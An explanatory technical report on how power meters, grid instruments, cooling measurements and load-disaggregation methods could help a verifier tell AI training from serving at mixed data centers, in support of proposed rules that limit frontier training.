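# Attributing power, cooling and network signals to individual workloads in data centers that mix AI training and serving

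## What is a mixed data center, and why would anyone need to tell its workloads apart?

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, that holds many computers and the electrical supply, cooling and network they need. A mixed data center, or mixed site, uses some of the same equipment to train AI models, run finished models and often handle unrelated customers' work. Sharing equipment makes commercial sense because AI chips are expensive, and the operator, the party that runs the site and controls its chips and schedules, loses money on every chip that sits idle.

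Mixing training and serving becomes a problem when an outside party, the verifier, has to check whether the operator is keeping to an agreement. Suppose the agreement limits only training. The verifier might get readings from a meter on the site's power line and from the cooling plant, and perhaps some network records. Most of these are totals for everything the site is running, while the agreement applies only to the training share.

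### Training and serving

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to turn input text into output text. Training is the search for good parameters. In the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own slice of the training data. It computes how every parameter should change to improve the model's predictions on that slice, and this list of changes is called the gradient. The groups then exchange their gradients over the network, average them, and apply the same update to every copy. No group can begin the next round until the exchange finishes, so they all have to wait for the slowest one.

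Engineers call this synchronous training. Thousands of chips compute and then wait at the same moments, often about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls with them. A large run continues day and night for weeks or months, with breaks when something fails.

Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefilling), then produces its answer one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time (decoding). When traffic grows, the operator adds serving replicas, which are copies of the model that run on their own groups of chips without waiting for one another. The total load therefore follows user demand, rising during the day, falling at night and fluctuating from moment to moment.

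It is tempting to picture training as one big coordinated job and serving as a scatter of small ones. The figures from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes unusually full accounts of its systems, spoil that picture. The company trained its V3 and R1 models on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in servers of eight, according to *How DeepSeek Did It*, a digest of its engineering paper. Its serving units are large too. AiNews gives four servers for a prefilling unit and 18 for a decoding unit, which makes 32 and 144 chips. The chips inside a unit exchange data constantly, because the model has many specialized sub-networks that sit on different chips. DeepSeek is not alone in this. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an outside group serving the same company's model on 12 servers of eight chips. (The "disaggregation" in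 that title means putting prefilling and decoding on different machines. In power measurement the word has another sense, which is estimating separate loads from a reading of their sum.)

The total chip counts are even closer. Zhidongxi (2025), a Chinese technology outlet, reported DeepSeek's figure of $87,072 for the cost of one day of serving at the end of February 2025. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, this comes to 1,814 chips on average. Answering the public's requests therefore took nearly as many chips as training the models had, so counting busy chips will not distinguish serving from training.

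Training coordinates chips across the whole run, while coordination in serving mostly stays within a single replica, and little more than text has to pass in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this difference by giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but links to the outside that are fast enough only for text, not gradients. DeepSeek's decoding unit of 144 chips would not fit in a group of that size, though a verifier could allow slightly larger groups.

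Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving. In this later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the parameters shift toward whatever scored well. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, requires running the model just as serving does. A good part of the computation in a training program may therefore resemble serving in measurements of power or traffic alone.

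### From the chip to the site feed

The smallest unit relevant here is the AI chip, usually a graphics processor, or GPU. A server commonly holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load. Several servers share a rack, a steel cabinet with its own power strips, and some newer designs make the rack one tightly linked machine of 72 chips. Rows of racks stand in a hall, which has its own electrical distribution, and a site may have one hall or a dozen. The site feed, a connection to the grid or to on-site generators, supplies all the halls through transformers and through batteries that cover short outages.

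A facility meter measures the total electricity used by a whole site or one hall. At the site level, that total usually includes the cooling plant. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and the pumps, fans and chillers that remove the heat use additional electricity. Where halls share a cooling plant, heat from different customers ends up in the same water.

The network has its own hierarchy. Inside a server, the chips exchange data over short, very fast links. A rack switch connects the servers in one rack, and a layer of larger switches, called the spine, connects the racks. Traffic between two servers in the same rack may never reach the spine, so the traffic a recording captures depends on where it is made.

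### Four ways of mixing

In the least mixed case, training and serving run in separate halls that share one power feed. A meter on each hall's supply would show how much power each workload uses, so attribution is difficult only because those meters are missing.

Separate racks in one hall are normal at a cloud provider, which rents machines to many tenants (customers whose equipment or jobs share the site). The 12 servers that SGLang Team used belonged to one such provider, Atlas Cloud. At 10 kilowatts each, they would draw about 120 kilowatts, as much as a few racks, and a meter on the hall would add this to the neighboring racks' draw. The verifier therefore needs readings for each rack and needs to know which tenant has which rack.

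Some machines switch between serving and training from hour to hour. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which repeats DeepSeek's own account, explains that DeepSeek uses all its servers to answer requests during the daytime peak and moves some of them to research and training at night, when few requests arrive. Researchers have also built schedulers that do this. One of them, Lyra, lends idle serving machines to training jobs and takes them back when requests pick up. Workloads that share machines this way are much harder for an outsider to tell apart than workloads with a fixed division, partly because a map of which workload has which rack goes out of date by evening. The nightly dip is also one of the clearer signs of serving, and if training fills it, the site's total load may stay almost flat, so that neither workload shows its usual daily shape.

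Two jobs can also share one chip. An operator can split an Nvidia data-center chip into as many as seven partitions, each with its own memory and job, or use software to alternate jobs on an undivided chip. A power meter outside the chip can't separate the jobs' power use, because the chip has only one supply. Fortunately for the verifier, sharing suits small jobs best. A frontier training run needs all of its chips' memory and speed, so an operator has little ordinary reason to split them.

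### What the verifier has to work out

The problem fits in a line. Write the power at the site feed at any moment as

P = T + S + O + C

where T is the power that training draws, S is serving, O is all other computing and C is cooling and electrical losses. The verifier has P, and perhaps a separate reading for C. The agreement is about T. If serving falls by a megawatt while training rises by a megawatt, P stays where it was, and no amount of precision in the meter helps.

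Telling workloads apart is harder in a large data center. A training run on 2,048 chips occupies 256 servers, which draw about 2.6 megawatts at 10 kilowatts each. That is about one-fortieth of the power on a 100-megawatt feed. The rest is background, meaning everything in the measurement that does not come from the workload the verifier is looking for, and it fluctuates on its own as requests come and go.

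So the verifier needs information besides the sum. This may be a feature of T that the other terms lack, such as the one-second rhythm. More often it will be the operator's own declaration, a list of the workloads on the site with their sizes and times. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that the declared uses of computing are what the operator claims and confirming that no large undeclared use exists. For known data centers, the second task means accounting for all the chips' time. Power meters help check whether the declared work adds up to the total that the sensors imply.

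Baker and colleagues treat confidentiality as a condition of verification, because companies and states fear the theft of their models, data and code. Measuring a workload's power use reveals far less to the verifier than inspecting its code, which helps protect these secrets but also leaves less evidence for identifying the workload. Much of the subject concerns this tradeoff.

How far the declaration helps depends on the operator. An honest operator's declaration supplies most of the answer, and the meter readings are needed only to confirm it. A careless operator might leave out an experiment that nobody logged or a batch of machines that moved to another team last week. Because these gaps are unplanned, a second set of readings has a fair chance of revealing them. An operator who is hiding a run will have thought about the readings in advance. Scher and Thiergart, who assume the adversary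 is a well-resourced state, judge that it is probably difficult to classify chips' activities by power draw and similar external measurements. They think it could become feasible if the verifier got temporary access to the code, because the verifier could then record what each kind of job looks like on those machines. A method that works well on an honest operator's site can fail completely when the operator is hiding a run, so the significance of any reported accuracy depends on which kind of operator the experimenters had in mind.

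People who ask whether training shows up on a power meter may want to know whether training is happening at all, how much computation ran, or which job or tenant a given signal belongs to. Evidence that answers one of these questions often leaves the others open. For example, a site might have two tenants, one that has declared a training run and one that has declared only serving. A regular pulse in the site's power is a good sign of training, but it is no use by itself here, because everyone already knows that training is under way. The verifier has to find out whether the whole pulse comes from the tenant that declared training. Similarly, a month's energy bill puts an upper limit on how much computation the chips can have done but doesn't show what kind it was. Network records might establish that 500 machines worked together all week without showing whether they were training a model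 or serving one.

### Rules that limit training and permit serving

Several proposals from November 2026 to "pace" frontier AI, or slow the development of the most capable models, have made telling workloads apart a practical concern. The proposals vary widely in whether measurements at a data center could check compliance with them.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, come closest to a rule that limits training and permits serving. They want AI companies to log every workload, publish the share of computing that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, and submit the figures to an outside auditor. The companies would then move computing away from work that makes models more capable. In their illustration, such work falls from 66% of a company's computing to 20%, while serving customers grows from 19% to 51%. These are percentages of chip-hours, converted to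 a common unit. A verifier with a power meter would have to translate them, because training and serving can draw different amounts of power on the same chip. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure would not withstand a company under pressure to cheat, and they estimate that further measures could hold the error to about 6%. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a harsher variant, a legal minimum for the fraction of computing that goes to outside customers. At 100%, a company could keep serving customers but could not train a frontier model.

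Both schemes sort computing by its purpose. Dean and Larsen put rollouts under internal inference, but count inference that serves capabilities research as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also count doubtful cases as capabilities work, arguing that wrongly counting a harmless activity does less damage than missing one that speeds up progress. An instrument that separated training from serving perfectly would therefore still misclassify some of this work.

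In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, rejects stopping or pausing AI development. He proposes, among other measures, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which customers could use a much stronger new model, but no one could use it to help improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A power meter would be close to useless for checking this rule, because a model puts the same kind of load on the chips whether it is writing training code for a researcher or billing software for a customer. Amodei would also let the government block commercial releases and internal training or deployment that pose an unacceptable risk, so serving one particular model could become illegal while other serving continued.

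Amodei had earlier floated a limit on the computing used for capabilities research, which a site's measurements might help to check. He now prefers to block models that cross capability thresholds without matching safeguards, as Parekh (2026) recounts in the newsletter post *AI*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, similarly calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the accompanying condition that each further step "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place", and thinks the whole proposal amounts to no limits at all. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist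 calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and finding it requires testing the model. The proposal would let companies serve models below the limit, and power readings would matter only as a hint that somebody was training a larger one.

Anthropic provides a clear real example of the problem. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company delayed pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Anthropic kept serving its existing models. To confirm the delay from a facility meter alone, someone would have to show that no part of a large, fluctuating total came from a pre-training run.

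Nobody has to infer Anthropic's workloads from power, cooling or network signals, because the company has agreed to outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and an evaluator with an employee's access can look at the job schedule. Rival governments are much less likely to let each other's inspectors see theirs. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), lists verifying compliance among the challenges of coordinating with authoritarian states. A verifier might have to rely on power, heat and traffic mainly in those cases.

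## What do the power meters and the cooling plant record?

A training run the size of DeepSeek's uses 2,048 chips in 256 servers, and its power draw dips at each gradient exchange, often about once a second. Whether a meter records that dip depends on where the meter is, how often it reports, and what equipment sits between it and the chips.

Measurements of a single server give an idea of the dip's size. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a server with eight H100 chips at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts in training and 1.9 when idle, compared with the manufacturer's maximum of 10.2. At the training figure, 256 servers would draw about 2.0 megawatts, compared with 2.6 under the usual allowance of 10 kilowatts each. If every server fell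 to idle during the exchange, the run's power would drop by about 1.5 megawatts.

That is close to the worst case. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip's power can fall close to its idle level while it communicates. But many training programs keep computing during part of the exchange, which makes the dip shallower.

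### Following the dip upward

The first meter is a sensor inside the chip. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) read these sensors every 0.1 seconds at the National Laboratory of the Rockies and report an error of about ±5%. Choukse and colleagues say that readings are available as often as every millisecond, but that only the 100-millisecond ones are reliable. Ten readings a second are enough to show a one-second power cycle. They measure only the chip's power, which excludes the server's ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards.

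A server's power supply carries all of these together. It converts the building's alternating current into direct current, and its circuits smooth out the fluctuations of less than a millisecond that individual processor events cause. Chips also exceed their rated power for up to 50 milliseconds, and most designs keep those spikes from passing the rack's power supplies. A dip that lasts a few tenths of a second passes through an ordinary supply almost unchanged.

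The next meter is in the rack's distribution unit, which is in effect a power strip. At Brookhaven each of these racks holds five servers, so in the worst case the strip's load would swing by 30 kilowatts out of 40. The site's monitoring software collects the strips' readings over the network, and Latif and colleagues worked with one reading a minute. At that rate the readings don't show the training cycle, although the power draw still swings. If a meter averages over a time T, a regular swing of frequency f keeps at most 1/(πfT) of its size, which is about 0.5% for a one-second cycle and a one-minute average. Some meters log a momentary value instead of an average. Each reading then falls at an arbitrary point in the training cycle, so the log shows scatter with no visible rhythm.

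A hall meter measures the total power of all the racks, including those that hold storage, network switches and ordinary processors. The chips in a synchronous run all dip at once, so their dips add up. Choukse and colleagues find that the swing grows in proportion to the number of chips. Fluctuations in unrelated jobs partly cancel one another, but those jobs and the steady load raise the total, which makes the dip a smaller fraction of it: 15% of the reading in a 10-megawatt hall, and 1.5% on a 100-megawatt feed. The hall's backup batteries do little to smooth the dip. They store only minutes' worth of energy, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), and operators install them for outages, not for repeated smoothing.

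The site feed also includes the power used by the cooling plant and the losses in transformers and other equipment. Vercellino and colleagues put computing at up to 90% of a site's load, so at least 10% is something else. According to ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, the utility can follow the total but can't see how it divides between computing and cooling. It compares planned with actual use over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. Averages that long show the daily shape of the load and the start or end of a big job, but not the one-second cycle.

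### Accurate meters and fast meters

The utility normally bills from the meter on the feed, so that meter has to be accurate. The current American standard, ANSI C12.1-2024, has three accuracy classes, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. ANSI explains that each number is the permitted percentage error at full load. The international standard, IEC 62053-22, has similar classes, 0.2S and 0.5S. *Revenue Accurate vs. Revenue Certified/Grade* (powerquality.blog, 2026) gives their limits as 0.2% and 0.5% under the most favorable electrical conditions, and wider otherwise.

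On a 100-megawatt feed, an error of 0.2% is 200 kilowatts, about the draw of 25 training servers.

A meter's accuracy class does not cover timing. A billing meter accurate to 0.1% that reports every 15 minutes cannot show a power pattern that repeats every second, while a chip's own sensor with a 5% error shows it clearly. A sensor that always reads 5% high still shows the dips at the right times. The error matters when readings from many sensors are added to get a total, particularly if the sensors all err in the same direction. For the 256 servers, a 5% error would be 100 kilowatts.

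### What instruments on the grid can capture

Grid engineers want to record fast power swings because a load that pulses by tens of megawatts can set long transmission lines oscillating or wear out the shafts of nearby generators. NASPI, a program that promotes better grid measurement with funding from the US Department of Energy, has examined whether present instruments are good enough. Its technical report, *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), finds that they are adequate for slow oscillations but often not for fast ones.

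Utilities' ordinary control systems update every one to five seconds, too slowly to follow a one-second cycle. The main faster instrument is the phasor measurement unit (PMU). It samples voltage and current thousands of times a second but sends out only the size, timing and frequency of the main 60-hertz wave, usually 30, 60 or 120 times a second. Power can be calculated from these values. If a PMU reports often enough, the international standard requires it to track oscillations accurately up to 2 hertz in the fast-responding class, or 5 hertz in the class that filters more heavily.

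The basic cycle of AI training falls within those limits. Chatterjee and colleagues put its frequency between 0.1 and 1 hertz. When they simulated a 1-hertz oscillation, its size was practically the same whether measured with the PMU method or from the raw waveform.

Power also fluctuates faster within each computing phase, and the PMU captures these fluctuations poorly. In another simulation, the load oscillated at 20 hertz with an amplitude of 4.8 megawatts. The raw waveform set off an alarm with a threshold of 3.5 megawatts, but the PMU data never reached that threshold. In the team's bench test, a commercial PMU reporting 60 times a second kept all of a 5-hertz oscillation but lost 9% of one at 8 hertz. At 27 hertz, it lost 72% in one setting and nearly everything in the other.

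A PMU can also record the wrong frequency. In October 2024 a PMU in Texas recorded a large load oscillating at about 7.5 hertz and 25 megawatts, but a waveform recorder at the same place showed that the true figures were about 23 hertz and 50 megawatts. The PMU reported 30 times a second, so it could not represent frequencies above 15 hertz. Whatever its filters let through from above that limit appeared at a lower frequency, in this case 30 minus 23, or about 7 hertz. A 29-hertz oscillation would likewise leave a faint trace at 1 hertz, where a verifier might expect a training run. The Texas load was a cryptocurrency mine, so an oscillation on a feed is not enough to establish that training is going on.

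Waveform recorders avoid these errors, but most save data only when a disturbance triggers them, and a steady training cycle may never do so. When the utility Dominion Energy recorded continuously at 66 substations, it collected 3.9 terabytes a day. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore favor a hybrid in which a computer beside the recorder analyzes the waveform and passes on a summary, while PMUs cover the slow oscillations. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) endorses this approach for the Department of Energy. A verifier interested in one site would have less data to handle than a utility, since Dominion's figure comes to about 60 gigabytes a day per substation.

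Suitable instruments exist, and even the common ones can record the basic training cycle. However, they can only record a cycle that reaches the power feed, and grid operators would prefer that these cycles not reach it.

### Batteries and power smoothing

Chatterjee and colleagues list limits that several grid operators have proposed on how much a data center's load may swing. American Transmission Company would cap oscillations faster than 0.1 hertz at 25 megawatts from peak to trough. The Texas grid operator would forbid repeated changes of more than 10 megawatts within five seconds. A run of 2,048 chips, swinging by 1.5 megawatts, satisfies both limits. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating, which would break both. Alberta's draft limit of 16 kilowatts per tenth of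 a second is far tighter, and the 2,048-chip run would break it too. Under most of these rules, the reason to smooth power is strongest for the largest runs, which are also the ones a limit on training would most likely cover.

One way to protect the grid is to keep the chips' power from falling so far. Some recent chips can hold their consumption above a set floor while they wait. Choukse and colleagues simulated this with a high floor on a recorded training run, and it increased energy use by 10.5%. Because the chip actually uses the extra power, its own sensor also shows a flatter signal, and no power meter at any level records the full original swing.

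Energy storage, by contrast, flattens only the load upstream of it. A capacitor or battery charges while the chips pause and discharges while they compute. The chips' own power draw swings as before, so a meter between the storage and the chips still records the whole cycle.

Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* reports a test in which the company trained a language model on a rack whose power supplies contained large capacitors. Power on the chip side kept fluctuating, but the rack's draw from the building largely stopped fluctuating, and its peak fell by 30%. The capacitors hold 65 joules for each chip. That would cover a shortfall of one kilowatt for 65 milliseconds, which fits with Jensen and colleagues' judgment that this hardware deals only with changes of up to about 60 milliseconds. A cycle with longer pauses would still show up in the rack's draw from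 the building. Santiago Grijalva, an engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the feature is limited to Nvidia's high-end systems, so many sites will not have it.

Batteries can cover longer pauses. EasyRider, a 10-kilowatt prototype that Jensen and colleagues built at Stanford, puts a battery and a filter next to the rack and limits changes in the load on the grid to 10% of the rack's rating per second. Dividing that rate, 0.1 per second, by 2π gives a cutoff frequency of 0.016 hertz. Above the cutoff, faster swings shrink proportionally more, so one that repeats every second is reduced to about 1.6% of its original size. If every rack in the 2,048-chip run had such a unit, the ripple on the site feed would fall from 1.5 megawatts to about 24 kilowatts, and every meter above the racks would read a nearly steady load.

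An operator can also put one large battery where the site connects to the grid, an arrangement that *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) reviews. This flattens the utility's reading but leaves the cycle in the site's internal wiring, where meters on the halls and racks can still record it. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* describes the control design for smoothing at this scale as an open challenge.

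Storage can smooth out the swings in a workload's power draw, but it can't hide much of the energy used. A battery has to discharge what it takes in, apart from some losses, and EasyRider's battery uses less than 1% of its capacity in normal operation. Over an hour, the feed still supplies all the energy the chips consumed. A meter upstream of a battery should show a flat load whether or not a training run is under way, so a verifier needs to know where the storage is before interpreting the load's shape.

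### The cooling plant as a second meter

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the heat leaving a hall is a second measure of the power entering it. At Brookhaven, water enters a heat exchanger in the rack's rear door at 15.5°C and leaves warmer. Measuring the heat it removes requires only sensors for the water's flow and its temperature on the way in and out.

Warming a kilogram of water by one kelvin (the same step as one degree Celsius) takes about 4,186 joules, which is water's specific heat, c. If m kilograms pass every second and each warms by ΔT, the heat carried away per second is

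Q = m × c × ΔT

For a 10-megawatt hall and a 10 K rise in water temperature, the flow m is 10,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 239 kilograms of water a second. At that flow, each megawatt of heat warms the water by 1 K.

The main difficulty is measuring the temperature rise accurately. An error of 0.1 K in a 10 K rise changes the calculated heat by 1%, or 100 kilowatts here, and any error in the flow adds to that. If the plant pumps twice as much water, so that it warms by only 5 K, the same 0.1 K error changes the result by 2%. Some heat may also leave in the air, since many AI sites combine air and liquid cooling. A good billing meter is several times more accurate than this heat measurement.

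Measuring the heat that reaches the cooling plant is useful to a verifier because it doesn't depend on the electrical meters or on where the power came from. According to ARI, xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee ran 20 gas turbines before it had its full grid connection. A meter on the grid connection would have missed their output, but the heat would still have reached the cooling plant. If a hall gives off clearly more heat than its declared power supply could produce, the declaration is incomplete. The cooling plant's own electricity use is a much poorer guide, because a heatwave raises it even when the computing hasn't changed.

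Heat is also slow. The water in the loop, the pipes and the metal of the heat exchangers all have to warm up before the outgoing temperature settles. In the simplest model, the loop is a single well-mixed body that takes K joules to warm by one kelvin. It stores whatever heat the chips put in and the flow has not yet carried out:

K × dΔT/dt = P − m × c × ΔT

Here P is the chips' power. If P is steady, the left side becomes zero and the earlier formula returns. If P changes suddenly, the temperature approaches its new value with a time constant τ = K / (m × c), covering 63% of the distance in one τ and 95% in three. If P swings regularly with frequency f, the heat in the outgoing water swings too, but its size is multiplied by

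1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

Suppose τ is 60 seconds, the value for a loop holding about 14 tonnes of water at this flow. Real plants will differ, and one with a large storage tank would respond more slowly. For a one-second cycle, 2πfτ is 377 and the factor is about 0.3%. The run's 1.5-megawatt swing is reduced to 4 kilowatts in the water, which changes the temperature by 0.004 K. A sensor with an error of 0.1 K is very unlikely to detect that change.

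Slow changes in power show up almost fully in the outgoing water's temperature. A swing that takes an hour keeps 99% of its size, so the nightly fall in serving would be visible. If the training run stops and its servers go idle, power falls by the same 1.5 megawatts and stays down, and within about three minutes the water is close to 1.5 K cooler. Cooling measurements can therefore check a hall's total and roughly date a large job's start and end, but they can't show training's cycle.

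## Can a total power reading be split into the jobs behind it?

A hypothetical site has 100,000 identical chips and a total draw of 60 megawatts. Each chip draws 1.0 kilowatt when training, 0.6 when serving and 0.1 when idle. The example leaves out cooling and the other parts of the servers, and assumes the meter is perfectly accurate. The verifier wants to know how many chips are training.

Let t, s and i be the numbers of chips that are training, serving and idle. The verifier knows two things about them:

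t + s + i = 100,000

1.0t + 0.6s + 0.1i = 60,000

Two equations can't determine three unknowns. Both hold for any t if s = 100,000 − 1.8t and i = 0.8t, as long as s isn't negative. The same reading therefore fits a site with anywhere from zero to about 55,600 chips in training.

| Training | Serving | Idle | Total draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 60 MW |
| 20,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 | 60 MW |
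| 40,000 | 28,000 | 32,000 | 60 MW |
| 55,556 | 0 | 44,444 | 60 MW |

A count of the idle chips would supply the missing equation. If 16,000 are idle, 20,000 are training. But that answer depends heavily on the assumed power figures. If a serving chip actually draws 0.65 kilowatts, the same reading and idle count mean about 10,900 chips are training, and at 0.55 kilowatts they mean about 27,100 are. An 8% error in one assumed figure changes the answer by a third or more, and the effect grows as the power draws of training and serving get closer together.

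In practice, training and inference draw similar shares of a chip's rated power. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) compares published measurements and finds that chips in training draw on average about 0.69 to 0.87 of their rated power. The range is 0.36 to 0.93 for online serving, in which users wait for answers, and 0.64 to 0.91 for offline inference, which processes requests in batches with nobody waiting. A chip drawing 0.8 of its rated power could therefore be doing any of the three.

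Timing is a better way to tell training and serving apart. Serving follows a daily rhythm, and *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that during training a site's power can drop within seconds toward an idle level of 20% to 25% and recover just as quickly. A verifier can look for these patterns in the total and try to split it into jobs, which is called top-down disaggregation. Alternatively, the verifier can start from a list of jobs, predict the total and compare the prediction with the meter reading.

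### From refrigerators to server racks

Disaggregation began in homes. *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Data Acquisition Method* (Hart, 1984) describes an MIT project to build a cheap device, installed at a house's electricity meter, that would determine how much electricity each major appliance used. Until then, load researchers had put a sensor on every appliance.

The device detects when the total power jumps from one steady level to another. Hart's *Nonintrusive Appliance Load Monitoring* gives the example of a refrigerator that draws 250 watts of ordinary power and 200 units of reactive power, which a motor's magnetic field takes from the line and returns in every cycle. A rise of that size means the refrigerator has switched on, and an equal fall means it has switched off. Multiplying the 250 watts by the time between the two gives the energy used. Hart's 1984 program tracked seventeen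 appliances this way in Hart's own house, but it needed their signatures in advance and could not learn new ones. In *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*, Hart also warned that the method could be used for surveillance because it needs no access to the building.

The 1984 report also lists the loads that are hard to identify, and a mixed site has all of them. One is the light dimmer, which can draw any amount of power and so produces no clean steps. Hart saw no satisfactory way to recognize such appliances, and serving replicas behave much like them because their power follows the flow of requests. Appliances that switch at the same moment are also hard to identify, because several combinations can explain one jump in power. This happens at a mixed site whenever a scheduler moves machines from serving to training.

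A total power reading also can't distinguish between identical appliances. If a house has two 100-watt bulbs, the meter shows how many are on but not which ones. Hart thought this would rarely matter to load researchers, who could work with the count. But it matters a great deal to a verifier, because training and serving run on identical chips.

Later household experiments ran into the same limits. In *Integration of Legacy Appliances into Home Energy Management Systems* (2014), accuracy depended mainly on the number, type and similarity of the appliances. The algorithm in *Complexity of Power Draws for Load Disaggregation* (2015) could not distinguish appliances with similar power levels. Large buildings are harder still, because many devices run at once and their signatures overlap, according to *Smart buildings as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). But a commercial site is more likely than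 a home to keep a detailed record of its equipment, which helps in building a database of signatures, according to *A comparison of non-intrusive load monitoring methods for commercial and residential buildings* (2014).

The researchers who brought disaggregation to data centers relied on the detailed records that data centers keep. *NIPD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) used software alone to estimate the power of each server in older data centers whose servers lack sensors. *Recent Projects and Open Datasets* (Tang) reports precise estimates for racks and servers at a site with 326 nodes. These methods estimate the power of each machine, but a machine may run several customers' jobs.

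*WattScope* (2023) splits total power readings from server and rack meters into individual jobs, using a machine-learning technique adapted from one for buildings. A neural network takes in 100 consecutive readings of the total. Convolution layers pick out short patterns such as a sharp rise, and recurrent layers (gated recurrent units, or GRUs) carry information from earlier readings to later ones. The readings were five minutes apart, so each window covers a little over eight hours. That is long enough to show how a job's load rises and falls through a working day, but the readings are too far apart to show the training cycle.

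The test data came from Microsoft's Azure cloud and Google, and covered jobs run on ordinary processors, not AI chips. The experimenters mostly calculated each job's power from its processor and memory use. The average error was 22.4% for a set of five jobs, about 9.2% across 1,100 servers and 7.1% in a test on physical machines. If the method had a 10% error at the example site, its estimate of 20 megawatts for training would be off by 2 megawatts, which is the entire draw of a 2,048-chip run.

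In *WattScope*'s tests, the error in the job of interest fell as the number of background jobs rose, because unrelated fluctuations partly canceled. *WattScope* notes that the opposite happens in buildings, where the error grows as more loads share a meter. The result is encouraging for anyone looking for one large job among many small ones. However, the experimenters retrained the network for each number of jobs, so it was always tested on mixtures like those it had been trained on. It also needed the number and type of the jobs, which came from the operator's scheduler.

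### A limit on every algorithm

Would a better network do better? Up to a point. Dong, Ohlsson and colleagues (2013), in *Fundamental Limits of Nonintrusive Load Monitoring*, worked out how well any algorithm at all could do, including ones that nobody has invented. They reduce the problem to a choice between two scenarios, such as whether a toaster or a kettle switched on. Each scenario would produce a known power signal, and random noise blurs what the meter records. If the two scenarios are equally likely and the noise is Gaussian and independent from one reading to the next, the chance of choosing correctly is at most

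½ × [1 + erf(d / (2√2 × σ))]

Here σ is the typical size of the noise in one reading, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1. The distance d between the two signals is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each reading. The best possible algorithm is right half the time when the signals are the same, where d is zero, and more often when they differ at all.

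Suppose two explanations of a site's power use predict totals that differ by 1 megawatt at every reading, and the background fluctuates by 2 megawatts. The best algorithm picks the correct explanation 60% of the time from a single reading, 84% from 16 readings and 99% from 100. This improvement requires the noise in successive readings to be independent. Fluctuations in serving can last for hours, so 100 readings from one afternoon may be only as informative as a handful of independent ones.

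Measuring for longer does not help distinguish the rows of the table above. If every chip drew a constant amount of power, the signal would be exactly the same with 20,000 chips in training as with 40,000. In that case d would be zero, and a verifier with a perfect meter could do no better than chance, even after a year. Only a difference in how the power draw varies over time could help, such as the one-second training cycle that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for in the combined load of one large run and many smaller ones.

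The meter also has to take readings often enough to show how power draw changes over time. Dong and colleagues measured real appliances 12 times a second. At that rate, an ideal algorithm could tell a toaster from a kettle, although it could tolerate far less noise than when telling a toaster from no appliance at all. With one reading every five seconds and the same noise, it did barely better than guessing.

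All these figures are optimistic about what a verifier could do, because the calculation gives the algorithm both signals in advance. A verifier would have to estimate what a site's training and serving look like. That is easier with measured profiles of each kind of job, which the bottom-up method also needs.

### Predicting the total from a job list

Bottom-up reconstruction runs in the opposite direction. The operator lists its jobs and how many chips each one uses. The verifier looks up how much power such a job draws per chip, adds the idle chips and the other parts of the servers, and scales the sum up for cooling and electrical losses. Whatever the meter shows beyond that is the residual:

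R = P − k × (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + H + I)

P is the metered power. Job 1 runs on n₁ chips that each draw power p₁, and the other jobs are numbered the same way. H is the power of the servers' ordinary processors and other parts, I is the power of the idle chips, and k is the ratio of the site's total power to the power used by its computing equipment. A residual near zero means that the declared work could account for the reading. If the residual stays large, either something is missing from the list or one of the verifier's figures is wrong.

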